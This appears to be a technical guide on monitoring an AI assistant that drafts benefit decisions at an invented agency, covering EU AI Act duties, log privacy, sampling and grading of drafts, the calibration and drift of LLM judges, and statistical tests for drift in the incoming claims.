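The Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of this tendency and can disregard or override the output. The article doesn't require anyone to measure over-reliance. Keeping a log also doesn't amount to oversight. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) treats the two as separate duties, and *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) notes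 that a record can meet the wording of the logging rule without supporting oversight.

Providers must also run post-market monitoring, which means tracking how a system performs once it is in use. *Article 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires them to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout the system's life. An organisation that only waits for complaints would struggle to meet that requirement.

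*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights also count as serious incidents, so a series of discriminatory refusals might qualify, while an extra 400 ordinary errors a week might not. The deadline runs from awareness, and an organisation that never grades its drafts will rarely know of an incident to report.

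Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on classification, logging, oversight and deployers' duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. So an agency that launches its assistant in 2027 may have until 2030. Switching to a new model might count as a significant change and end that grace period, which is another reason to keep dated version records.

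The duties on post-market monitoring and incident reports are less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of both. But the rules that define a high-risk system start only in December 2027, so an authority probably could not enforce either duty against the agency before then. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans, and in August 2026 Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance on incident reports as a draft.

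The White House budget office's April 2025 memo M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to monitor some AI systems continuously, as Rao and colleagues note. It applies to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions about benefits. Agencies had a year to introduce testing, monitoring, staff training and a route to human review for these systems, or stop using them, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memo has no equivalent of the European six-month minimum for keeping logs, and it doesn't bind the states, which administer many American benefits.

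### Files on claimants and on employees

The European Union's general data protection law already applies to the agency's logs. The agency must have a specific purpose for using personal data, use no more than that purpose requires, and delete the data when it is no longer needed. A log of sickness claims also contains health data, which, like data on ethnic origin and religion, belongs to the special categories that the law protects more strictly.

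This makes discrimination hard to detect, because the agency can't compare how caseworkers treat two groups without knowing who belongs to which. Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added to the AI Act, lets deployers process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must pseudonymise the special-category data, restrict access to it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. They also may not pass it to other parties, which appears to rule out sending it to an outside vendor's model for grading. Article 4a doesn't require deployers to carry out these checks.

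The same log shows that caseworker C118 signed a refusal after 40 seconds. A manager could use thousands of such entries to rank staff, but a caseworker who had studied the claim before opening the draft might need only 40 seconds. Under Article 26, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. National laws and collective agreements can go further, under a provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk uses in Annex III include AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour, so the monitoring tool could itself become a high-risk system if the agency had a model score each caseworker's habits from the logs.

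Monitoring individual caseworkers can also distort the measurement. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to be right. Caseworkers who know that their manager reads their overrides have more reason to accept the system's recommendation.

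Some organisations avoid the problem by not recording who the user is. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up Langfuse, an open-source logging tool, in about 32 person-hours. Its logs identify the customer organisation but not the individual user, and the paper warns that identifying individuals could conflict with privacy. If the benefits agency did the same, it would have a single override rate for all 400 caseworkers. A rate of 4% could mean that every caseworker rejects two drafts in 50, or that half reject four in 50 and the other half reject none.

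### What each safeguard hides

Redaction removes names, addresses and similar details before anyone reads the text. It works well for grading, since reviewers can apply the savings rule without knowing who the claimant is. But without names, reviewers can't tell whether caseworkers check refusals less carefully when the claimant has a foreign name. If the software also removes amounts of money, reviewers can't tell whether the savings exceed the limit.

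Redaction also protects people less than it seems to. Timestamps and details of activity could help someone identify a user even when the identifier reveals nothing, according to research on AI agents cited by Rao and colleagues. A description such as "blind baker with five children" is also enough to identify someone in a small town.

Role-based access leaves the text intact but gives each group of employees only what its work requires. Graders might see drafts without the caseworker's code, and managers might see totals for teams of at least ten. But graders would then not notice if most of the errors they found came from one office, and managers might miss a serious problem. If nine members of a team catch 80% of bad drafts and the tenth signs everything unread, the team catches 72%, which looks like a slight weakness in everyone. Restrictions also slow investigations, as they did for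 Anthropic in 2025. The agency can prepare by naming someone who may open the full records for a limited time and must write down the reason.

A third option is to delete the text early and keep the measures taken from it, such as the grade, the type of error, the versions and the outcome. The agency can then follow its error rate for years but can't check the old drafts for anything it didn't measure at the time. OpenAI's staff could count mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers only because they had answers to search. If the agency later tightens its definition of a material error, it can't regrade last year's drafts, so it can't compare its old baseline with the new measurements.

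Keeping only the graded sample in full would solve much of this. At 200 drafts a week, the sample comes to 10,400 a year, or 1% of the total. A schedule for the invented agency might look like this:

| Record | Who may read it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of every draft and its inputs | Reviewers working on a named claim | 12 months, or until an appeal ends |
| Graded sample, with names replaced by codes | Graders and the monitoring team | 3 years |
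| Measures for each draft, without text | Monitoring team | 5 years |
| Key that links codes to caseworkers | Two named officials outside line management | 12 months |
| Totals for teams of ten or more | Managers | 5 years |

These retention periods are examples, and the agency would have to justify each one under data protection law. A row of measures with a claim number is still personal data, even after the text has been deleted.

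### Letting a model read the logs

Anthropic took a different approach in 2024 with Clio, a system in which a language model reads conversations and people see only summaries of groups. The model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then converts each description into numbers that represent its meaning and uses them to group similar conversations. A model gives each group a title and arranges the groups under broader headings. Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations and also checks for any personal details that remain.

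Unlike a fixed list of measures, the summaries can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. At the benefits agency, they might show that questions about self-employment have doubled, or that many caseworkers ask for "grounds for refusing" instead of asking whether the claimant is eligible.

Rao and colleagues report that Clio's developers described a trade-off between privacy and detail, and warned that patterns found in one AI system may not hold in another. If the agency discarded groups of fewer than 50 drafts, it would miss a fault that affects 20 drafts a week. A monitor who sees only group summaries also couldn't trace a bad pattern to a particular claim and correct it.

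Researchers have since used similar methods on a larger scale. Anthropic's Economic Index, launched in 2025, used Clio to match millions of conversations with occupational tasks. OpenAI published an aggregate study of ChatGPT use the same year. Sharma and colleagues looked beyond topics to how conversations might distort users' beliefs and decisions. Their approach is closer to what a monitor of user bias needs, but the results depend on how well the model judges each conversation.

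Clio relies on the model to leave out private details and offers no mathematical guarantee that it will. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed Urania, which adds differential privacy. Differential privacy adds controlled random noise so that adding or removing any single record barely changes the published result. The noise distorts results for small groups most, and a new fault may first appear in one of those groups.

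None of these methods would find the outdated savings limit unless someone had told the model to check it. The summary "Caseworker requests a refusal because of savings" would be accurate for both a correct draft in March and a wrong one in April.

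## Measuring answer quality from a sample of logs

To find out how many drafts are wrong, someone has to compare them with the rules in force and the facts of each claim. The agency can't check 20,000 drafts a week by hand, so its reviewers grade a sample. A model judge could grade every draft, but it makes mistakes too, and people have to measure those mistakes before the agency can rely on the judge's count.

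### Choosing which drafts to grade

A simple random sample of 200 gives each of the week's 20,000 drafts a 1% chance of selection, so the share of sampled drafts with errors estimates the share in all 20,000 without adjustment. The sample should be spread over the whole agency. If reviewers instead took all 50 drafts from each of four caseworkers, they would get many similar claims with similar errors. With a correlation of only 0.05 between drafts from the same caseworker, those 200 drafts would provide about as much information as 58 drawn at random.

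Simple random sampling works badly for small groups. In the invented example, the self-employed make 10% of the claims, and the assistant gets 13% of theirs wrong, against 3% for employees. A sample of 200 contains about 20 of their drafts, with two or three errors. If the assistant's error rate for the self-employed jumped to 23%, the overall rate would rise only from 4% to 5%. Dolin and colleagues warn that averages can hide such a decline in a subgroup.

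Stratified sampling fixes the number of drafts from each group in advance. If reviewers grade 100 drafts from each group, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) for the self-employed falls from 7.5 percentage points to 3.4. The agency then has to weight the results by each group's share of claims, which gives 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 13% = 4%. Without the weights, the average would be 8%. The estimate of the overall rate is slightly less precise, with a standard error of 1.6 points instead of 1.4.

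Risk-weighted sampling selects a larger share of the drafts that are likely to be wrong. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of a week's 20,000 drafts as doubtful, for example because the retrieved documents matched the claim poorly, and 400 of them contain a material error. The other 19,000 also contain 400 errors. Reviewers who grade 100 drafts from each group will find about 42 errors. Each graded draft from the doubtful group represents 10 drafts and each one from the other group represents 190, so the estimate is 40 × 10 + 2.1 × 190 ≈ 800 errors, or 4%. In this example, a simple random sample of 200 would be equally precise but would give reviewers only about eight errors to learn from.

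The second pile is worth checking even though 98% of its drafts are fine, because it contains half of all the errors and drift can easily add more. When the savings limit rises in April, an assistant that still uses the March regulations has no basis for marking its refusals as doubtful, because the retrieved document matches the claim. If all 400 extra errors fall among the drafts the system was sure about, reviewers who grade only doubtful drafts will find the same 40% error rate before and after the drift.

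*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this in a simulation where a cheap judge scored every item and a better, more expensive judge scored selected items. Quality fell only in items that the cheap judge rated highly. Sending the cheap judge's borderline items to the better judge revealed the decline only when so many were sent that the cost was almost 90% of the cost of sending everything. Sending a random 30% of items revealed it in about seven out of ten runs, at 43% of the full cost.

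Netflix includes high-confidence cases in its human review. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model judge that checks short texts explaining why the service recommends a film. Each week, people grade about 300 of these texts, drawn in fixed shares from those the judge passed at once, those it passed after a revision and those it rejected. The sample includes extra texts about new titles, where Netflix expects problems to appear first.

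Target, a large American retailer, uses a system called MOSS to monitor its product recommendations and search results. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) explain in *MOSS* that the system samples popular products more often but guarantees rare ones a minimum chance of being sampled. They note that the resulting averages describe this weighted sample rather than the whole catalogue. These averages are acceptable for spotting faults that many customers would see, but the agency needs the weights to report an error rate.

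A more elaborate method can reduce the number of interactions people need to review. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Adobe monitors an assistant that answers marketers' questions about its software and their own data. Adobe converts each question and answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then chooses a small weighted set, called a coreset, whose weighted total is close to the total for all interactions. In the paper's tests, 400 interactions chosen this way estimated the shares of different errors as accurately as 555 chosen at random. The method assumes that answers with similar meanings are of similar quality, which is doubtful for refusals before and after the change in the savings limit. The agency should probably start with random or stratified samples, because their uncertainty is easy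 to calculate.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Adobe's reviewers grade errors by whether the user could notice them and get a better answer. The examples in the last column come from the invented agency.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | The answer looks right but is wrong | A refusal based on the March savings limit |
| Severity 1 | The answer looks wrong, and the user can't get a right one | The draft gives no earnings for a claimant with a job, however often the caseworker tries again |
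| Severity 2 | The answer looks wrong, but the user can recover by rephrasing | The letter breaks off, and a request for a shorter one produces a complete letter |

Adobe concentrates on severity 0 errors and aims to keep them below 5%. The agency's 4% would already meet that target, but 800 wrong drafts a week matter more in a benefits office than in a marketing department, so the agency would have to set its own. It should also record how much harm each error could do, because severity 0 can include both a €5 underpayment and a wrong refusal that makes someone lose their home.

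The grades are useful because the same number of bad drafts can pose very different risks. Suppose 300 of the 800 bad drafts look right before a model upgrade, and 600 of 800 look right after it. The error rate is still 4%, but caseworkers will miss more of the errors.

Maharaj and colleagues found the definitions too subjective for a large team of reviewers. Whether an answer "looks wrong" depends on whether the user is an expert or a novice, for example. They therefore replaced the single judgement with a decision tree of narrower questions and derived the severity from the answers. Experts settle disagreements. At the agency, the questions might be:

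1. Does the proposed decision follow from the rules in force on the date of the claim?
2. Do the amounts in the draft match those in the file?
3. Does the letter state the right to appeal?
4. Could a caseworker see the fault by reading only the draft?

Reviewers can also become stricter or more lenient over the months, which would look like drift in the assistant. The agency can check for this by hiding some drafts from the baseline period in each new batch and seeing whether they get the same grades as before.

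### When reviewers disagree

Suppose two reviewers grade the same 200 drafts and each marks eight as having errors. Both mark the same five drafts, and each marks three more that the other passed. They give the same grade to 194 drafts, or 97%, but agree on only five of the 11 that either of them marked.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Its formula is κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>e</sub>), where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the reviewers graded independently. Two people who each marked a random 4% of drafts would agree on 92.3% of all drafts, so here κ = (0.97 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.61.

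*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes that at least two experts grade each item without knowing whether a person or a model produced it, and that a third settle disagreements. If kappa is below 0.6, it proposes revising the grading instructions before using the measure for any decision. The two reviewers at the agency would narrowly meet that threshold.

This threshold is hard to meet when errors are rare. Two experts at Target agreed on 85% of 498 product recommendations, but their kappa was only 0.49, because so few recommendations were bad (17.5%) that chance alone would have produced 71% agreement. Nesen and colleagues report that adjusting kappa for this imbalance raised it to 0.71. The disputed cases are more informative. If most of them concern one question, such as whether a missing calculation misleads the claimant, the agency can settle it with a rule.

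Reviewers also shouldn't see the model judge's verdict before they give their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 audit of recommendation systems, displayed the judge's verdict on the form people used for labelling, and acknowledges that this pulls their labels towards it. The agency's reviewers shouldn't see whether the caseworker accepted the draft either.

### How many drafts to grade

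Eight errors in 200 drafts give an estimated error rate of 4%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 2.0% to 7.7%, so a single week's sample is too small to distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 6%. Ali and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for proportions near zero.

To estimate a rate p to within a margin δ with 95% confidence, reviewers need to check about n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/δ² randomly sampled drafts. For a rate of 4% and a margin of one percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.04 × 0.96/0.01² ≈ 1,475 drafts. The total number of drafts hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so an office with 200,000 drafts a week would also need about 1,475 reviews.

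Detecting a rise is a different problem. The agency has to choose how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it can afford to miss a real change. With a one-sided 5% test, it raises a false alarm one time in 20 when the rate is still 4%. With 80% power, it detects a rise to 6% four times out of five. If it knows the old rate p<sub>0</sub> exactly and wants to detect a new rate p<sub>1</sub>, the number of reviews is

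n = [1.645 √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.84 √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))]² / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)².

| Question | Drafts to grade | Time at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|
| What is the rate, to within one point, if it is near 4%? | 1,475 | Just over 7 weeks |
| Has it risen from a known 4% to 6%? | 680 | About 3½ weeks |
| Has it risen from 4% to 6%, if the old rate also comes from a sample? | 1,470 in each period | Just over 7 weeks for each |
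| Has it risen by more than one point from a known 4%, if it is now 6%? | 3,120 | Almost 16 weeks |

The third row requires more than twice as many reviews per period as the second because both rates are uncertain. After a year of reviewing 200 drafts a week, the agency would have estimated its average rate to within 0.4 points and could treat it as known, provided that the assistant had been stable all year.

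The last row follows a suggestion by Dolin and colleagues, who test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. This avoids alarms about changes too small to matter. However, the test must then distinguish 5% from 6%, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of reviews needed.

The agency could vary how many drafts it grades each week, with 100 in quiet weeks and 700 in the week after a model upgrade, when a change is most likely and the log shows exactly when it began. But these calculations are for a single planned comparison. Repeating the test every week will produce more false alarms, so continuous monitoring needs sequential methods.

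### What a model judge's count means

A model judge can grade every draft on the day it appears. Suppose it flags 80% of the drafts with a material error (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the correct ones (its specificity). If 800 of the 20,000 drafts are bad, the judge flags 640 of them, along with 960 of the 19,200 good ones. The flagged share is 8%, twice the true error rate, and most of the flagged drafts are fine. If drift raises the number of bad drafts to 1,200, the judge flags 960 bad drafts and 940 good ones. The flagged share rises by less than a fifth, to 9.5%, although the true error rate has risen by half, from 4% to 6%.

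If the agency knows the sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), it can calculate the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows the derivation. The share of drafts that the judge flags, p, consists of correct flags and false ones: p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ), where θ is the true error rate. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

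θ = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

The agency's θ was (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.75 = 4% before the drift and 0.045/0.75 = 6% after it.

The correction depends on estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which come from drafts that people have also graded. When errors are rare, specificity matters far more. If the agency's figure for specificity is off by one point, the corrected error rate is off by about 1.3 points, compared with only 0.05 points for the same mistake in sensitivity. With 200 randomly chosen drafts for calibration, of which about 192 are good, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. An estimate based only on the reviewers' grades for those 200 drafts would have a standard error of 1.4 points, so the agency would do better to use that instead.

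With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. In the audit of recommendation systems, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, handles this better. It estimated sensitivity from 70 pairs and specificity from 94, and set the corrected rate to zero when the judge flagged fewer pairs than expected from false alarms alone. Its confidence interval includes the uncertainty about the judge because it was calculated by redrawing both the data and the judge's accuracy 10,000 times. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also gives an interval that includes this uncertainty, and a method for dividing the calibration labels between good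 and bad cases.

### Combining many judge grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference estimates the error rate from the judge's grades for all drafts, then corrects the estimate using a random sample that people have also graded. Suppose the judge flags 8% of the 20,000 drafts. In a random sample of 200, it flags 17 drafts (8.5%), but reviewers find errors in nine of the 200 (4.5%). The judge overstated the rate in the sample by four points, so the agency subtracts that from 8% and estimates an error rate of 4%.

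As Ali and colleagues note, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, and becomes more precise as the judge improves. Their claim that an organisation can evaluate hundreds of outputs while paying for tens of expert gradings is too optimistic for errors as rare as the agency's. With this judge and 200 human grades, the standard error is 1.65 points, again worse than the 1.4 points from the human grades alone, because the judge's many false flags add noise.

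A refinement, PPI++, avoids this problem by weighting the judge's ratings according to how well they track human grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the estimate as the error rate people found in the sample, plus λ times the difference between the error rate the judge reports for all drafts and the rate it reports for the sample. For the agency's judge, the best λ is about 0.39, so the estimate is 4.5% + 0.39 × (8% − 8.5%) ≈ 4.3%. The standard error falls to about 1.2 points, as if people had graded 280 drafts instead of 200.

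The gain from 20,000 machine grades is small. But with a judge that has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the same 200 human grades would give an estimate about as precise as almost 800 human grades alone, so it is worth improving the judge before using it more widely. The judge's grades can also help reviewers find examples of errors, even when they add little to the estimate of the error rate.

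### How well judges agree with experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies. In the 13 for which it compares agreement rates, LLM judges agreed with experts in 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten studies with a value for it, with a median of 0.78. Judges generally did better on well-defined tasks, such as checking facts against a record, than on open-ended ones, such as counselling. Agreement also depends on the reference standard. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

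Newer models can match experts on some tasks. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts and several models score 72 research ideas. The scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59 on average, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. For weaker models, the correlation with the experts was as low as 0.43. But on the soundness of an idea, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested how AI agents plan experiments, the judge's scores on individual cases correlated with those of two experts at 0.41 and 0.54, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.73. With only 60 cases, the confidence intervals overlap.

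The agency most needs to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity on its own drafts. None of these figures provides them, so the agency has to measure them. Because 96% of the drafts are correct, a judge that passed every draft would agree with a perfect reviewer 96% of the time but never find an error. A judge's scores can also correlate well with reviewers' scores even if the judge is consistently too lenient.

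A judge may miss most of an assistant's problems. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared a food and drink ordering assistant's automatic quality gate with a thorough human review of test conversations. In one batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

In a set of 220 conversations, the underlying judge produced 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or order confirmation. But its grading instructions covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded 113 of the notes as brand voice problems. These scores had no effect on the gate anyway, because its builders had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The agency could make the same mistake by having its judge grade only tone, clarity and completeness, none of which covers an outdated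 savings limit.

Adding a second judge doesn't remove the need for human grades. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found that two models agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every aspect of literature reviews, including those where they agreed poorly with experts. The paper suggests that both preferred polished writing over well-supported claims. Two judges with the March savings limit in their instructions would likewise agree that the April refusals are correct.

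### When the judge changes

A judge that runs on a vendor's servers can change without notice, as the assistant can. The table shows what happens if the agency keeps correcting with the old figures of 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity after the judge's specificity changes.

| True error rate | Judge's actual specificity | Share of drafts flagged | "Corrected" error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 95% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
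| 6% | 95% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| 4% | 93% | 9.9% | 6.6% |
| 6% | 97% | 7.6% | 3.5% |

In the third row, the assistant hasn't changed, but the agency would conclude that it had become much worse and might withdraw a harmless update. In the last row, the assistant has become worse, but a slightly more lenient judge makes it look better than before.

Li proposes that the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of human-graded items, called anchors. Because the anchors and their human grades stay the same, a lasting change in the judge's scores for them must come from the judge. Li tested this with a real change of judge model, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five ordinary items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one check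 for every 20 items, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs for each type of text.

The agency would need even more anchors to detect a small decline in the judge's accuracy. If specificity falls from 95% to 93%, the judge will wrongly flag about 14 of 200 correct anchor drafts instead of 10. Most of the anchors should be correct drafts, since specificity affects the result more than sensitivity does.

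Anchors can miss judge drift, which *PromptOps* (2026) defines as a loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the people it should imitate. This can happen when the cases or the policies change. In April, the agency's judge might still apply the old limit of €10,000. It would grade the March anchors perfectly but pass refusals that are wrong under the new rules. To detect this, reviewers have to grade new drafts under those rules. Prediction-powered inference also uses these grades to correct the estimate, because the sample now includes the judge's new mistakes.

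A new model in the assistant can cause the same trouble, because a judge may be better at grading one model's answers than another's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The agency's judge has a J of 0.75, and a judge that guesses has a J of zero. On biology questions, a judge built on Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. With a gap like that, using one calibration for both models can make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The agency should therefore measure its judge's accuracy again on the new model's drafts after an upgrade.

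Netflix compares its judge with human raters every week. At least three raters grade each sampled text, and the majority decides the correct grade. The judge must score no more than two standard deviations below the average rater on each measure. This allows for weeks with difficult texts, but careless raters who disagree a lot also make the test easier to pass. The judge always passed in the five-week trial that Kong and colleagues report, so they haven't yet seen how the system responds to real judge drift. The raters did find problems that didn't show up in the scores, such as comparisons between stand-up comedians from very different cultures.

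### How MOSS watches its own judge

MOSS has run for more than six months. Every four hours, its judge, OpenAI's o3, rates the fit of a sample of recommended products from 1 to 10, and a score of 3 or less raises an alert. On the human-graded recommendations, the version in use caught 58% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 12% of the good ones. About half of its alerts were right. If the agency's judge were no better, only about one in six of its flags would be right, because errors are much rarer at the agency.

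Even so, Target has found two real faults with MOSS. In one case, the software filled empty places in a list of children's books with adult novels. A test with 99 products showed that a new method would reduce the share of recommendations with an alert from 41.6% to 9.8%, a difference large enough for a mediocre judge to detect easily.

In an earlier review of 116 alerts, experts considered 98 worth acting on, although only 65 met the strict definition of a bad recommendation. Reviewing only alerts can show how many are useful, but not how many bad recommendations the judge missed.

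After each run, MOSS stores the average score, the alert rate and the identity of the judge for each type of recommendation. It then makes two comparisons:

| Comparison | Warning | Critical alert |
|---|---|---|
| Current run against the past 7 days, about 42 runs | Average score down 1.5 points, or alert rate up 15 percentage points | Down 2.5 points, or up 25 percentage points |
| Past 7 days against the past 30 days | Average score down 1 point, or alert rate up 10 percentage points | Down 2 points, or up 20 percentage points |

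MOSS also raises an alert if the average score suddenly rises by two points, since a fault in the data is more likely than a sudden improvement. To avoid noise, it sends no drift alerts until it has three days of history.

These checks can't distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the recommendations, so Nesen and colleagues intend them to complement regular grading of a fixed set. When they gave GPT-5, as the judge, a prompt adjusted for o3, its score for separating good from bad recommendations fell from 0.84 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

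Target's staff chose the limits by judgement and haven't yet measured how quickly the limits detect a real change or how often they give false alarms. The limits would be far too wide for the agency, because the slip in specificity from 95% to 93% raises the share of flagged drafts by only 1.9 percentage points, well below the lowest warning level in MOSS. With 20,000 drafts a week, chance typically moves that share by about 0.2 points, so the agency could set a limit of one point. But real drift from 4% to 6% would also exceed that limit, raising the share by 1.5 points, so the agency would need its anchors and fresh human grades to distinguish real drift from a slip in specificity.

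## Detecting drift

Fresh human grades are expensive, but the agency can detect some drift without them. Tests on the inputs need no grades. Probe sets need correct answers to a fixed set of cases, but someone writes those answers once and updates them only when the rules change. Tests on graded samples need new grades every week, but they are the only tests that measure the error rate on real claims.

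### Comparing new claims with old ones

Banks have long monitored inputs because outcomes arrive late. A bank that lends to 100 people may have to wait a year to learn how many of them default. In the meantime, it can check whether current applicants still resemble the people whose data it used to build its credit model. The usual measure, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, is the population stability index:

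PSI = Σ (p<sub>j</sub> − q<sub>j</sub>) ln(p<sub>j</sub>/q<sub>j</sub>).

Here q<sub>j</sub> is the share of inputs in category j during the baseline period, and p<sub>j</sub> is the share now. If the self-employed go from 10% to 30% of the agency's claims, the PSI is 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.1) − 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a major one.

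The index doesn't show whether the change does any harm, as these invented cases illustrate:

| What happens at the agency | PSI | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The self-employed, whose claims the assistant handles badly, go from 10% to 30% of claims | 0.27 | Rises from 4% to 6% |
| Heating claims, which it handles as well as any others, go from 10% to 30% | 0.27 | Stays at 4% |
| A rare type of claim, which it always gets wrong, goes from 1% to 3% | 0.02 | Rises from 4% to about 6% |
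| The vendor's update makes the model worse, and the claims stay the same | 0 | Rises from 4% to 6% |

The index also can't distinguish a change in the population from a change in how the agency records it. If the agency rewords the question about self-employment on its form, the number of claimants recorded as self-employed could jump overnight.

du Pisanie and colleagues consider the rules of thumb hard to justify statistically, but they also doubt that p-values are useful for the large samples common in practice. With 20,000 claims a week, a rise in the self-employed share from 10% to 10.5% is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02), yet it would add only 0.05 percentage points to the error rate.

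The PSI needs categories. For a quantity such as savings or the length of a request, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two cumulative distributions and takes the largest gap between them:

D = max<sub>x</sub> |F<sub>new</sub>(x) − F<sub>old</sub>(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of claims with a value of x or less. Suppose 80% of claimants had savings of €10,000 or less in March, and 72% do in May. If the gap is no larger at any other amount, D is 0.08. With 20,000 claims from each period, chance produces a gap above 0.014 only one time in 20, so this change is clearly real. With 200 claims from each, the limit would be 0.136 and the test would miss it. Here the test would give the agency a useful hint, because the higher savings limit has attracted new applicants. But it would give the same result if the assistant had applied the new limit correctly from the first day.

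*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, notes that the standard measures in commercial monitoring tools are the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for continuous data and the population stability index (PSI) for categories. Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson-Darling test, which is related to Kolmogorov-Smirnov, when changes in rare cases matter most.

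If the agency tests each variable separately, it can miss changes in how they combine. Suppose 10% of claimants are self-employed, 10% claim for a disability, and 1% are in both groups. If the overlap rises to 5% while each group stays at 10%, neither variable's distribution changes, but the assistant gets a much larger share of complicated claims.

### Comparing whole texts

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such combinations. Software first turns each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the claims within each period and across the two periods:

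MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are old claims, y and y′ are new claims, E is the average over pairs, and k is a similarity score. If the average similarity is 0.60 among March claims, 0.62 among April claims, and 0.55 between March and April claims, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12.

To test whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the software pools the claims, assigns the labels "March" and "April" at random, and recalculates the value many times. If four of 999 random splits reach 0.12, the p-value is 0.005. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) use this shuffling method in *ASK-NN* and point out that the computation needed for MMD grows with the square of the number of texts. Comparing all the claims from two weeks at the agency would involve about 800 million pairs, while sampling 1,000 claims from each week would reduce that to two million.

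One proposed test, which takes less computation, counts how often an old text's nearest neighbour is also an old text. It did well against maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on artificial data and in detecting machine-written text and hallucinations, but those tasks are quite different from finding slow drift in a stream of claims.

A significant MMD shows the agency that the texts differ, but not how. If a charity gives its clients a new template letter, MMD could jump even if the clients' circumstances haven't changed. Like any test on inputs alone, MMD also can't detect pure concept drift.

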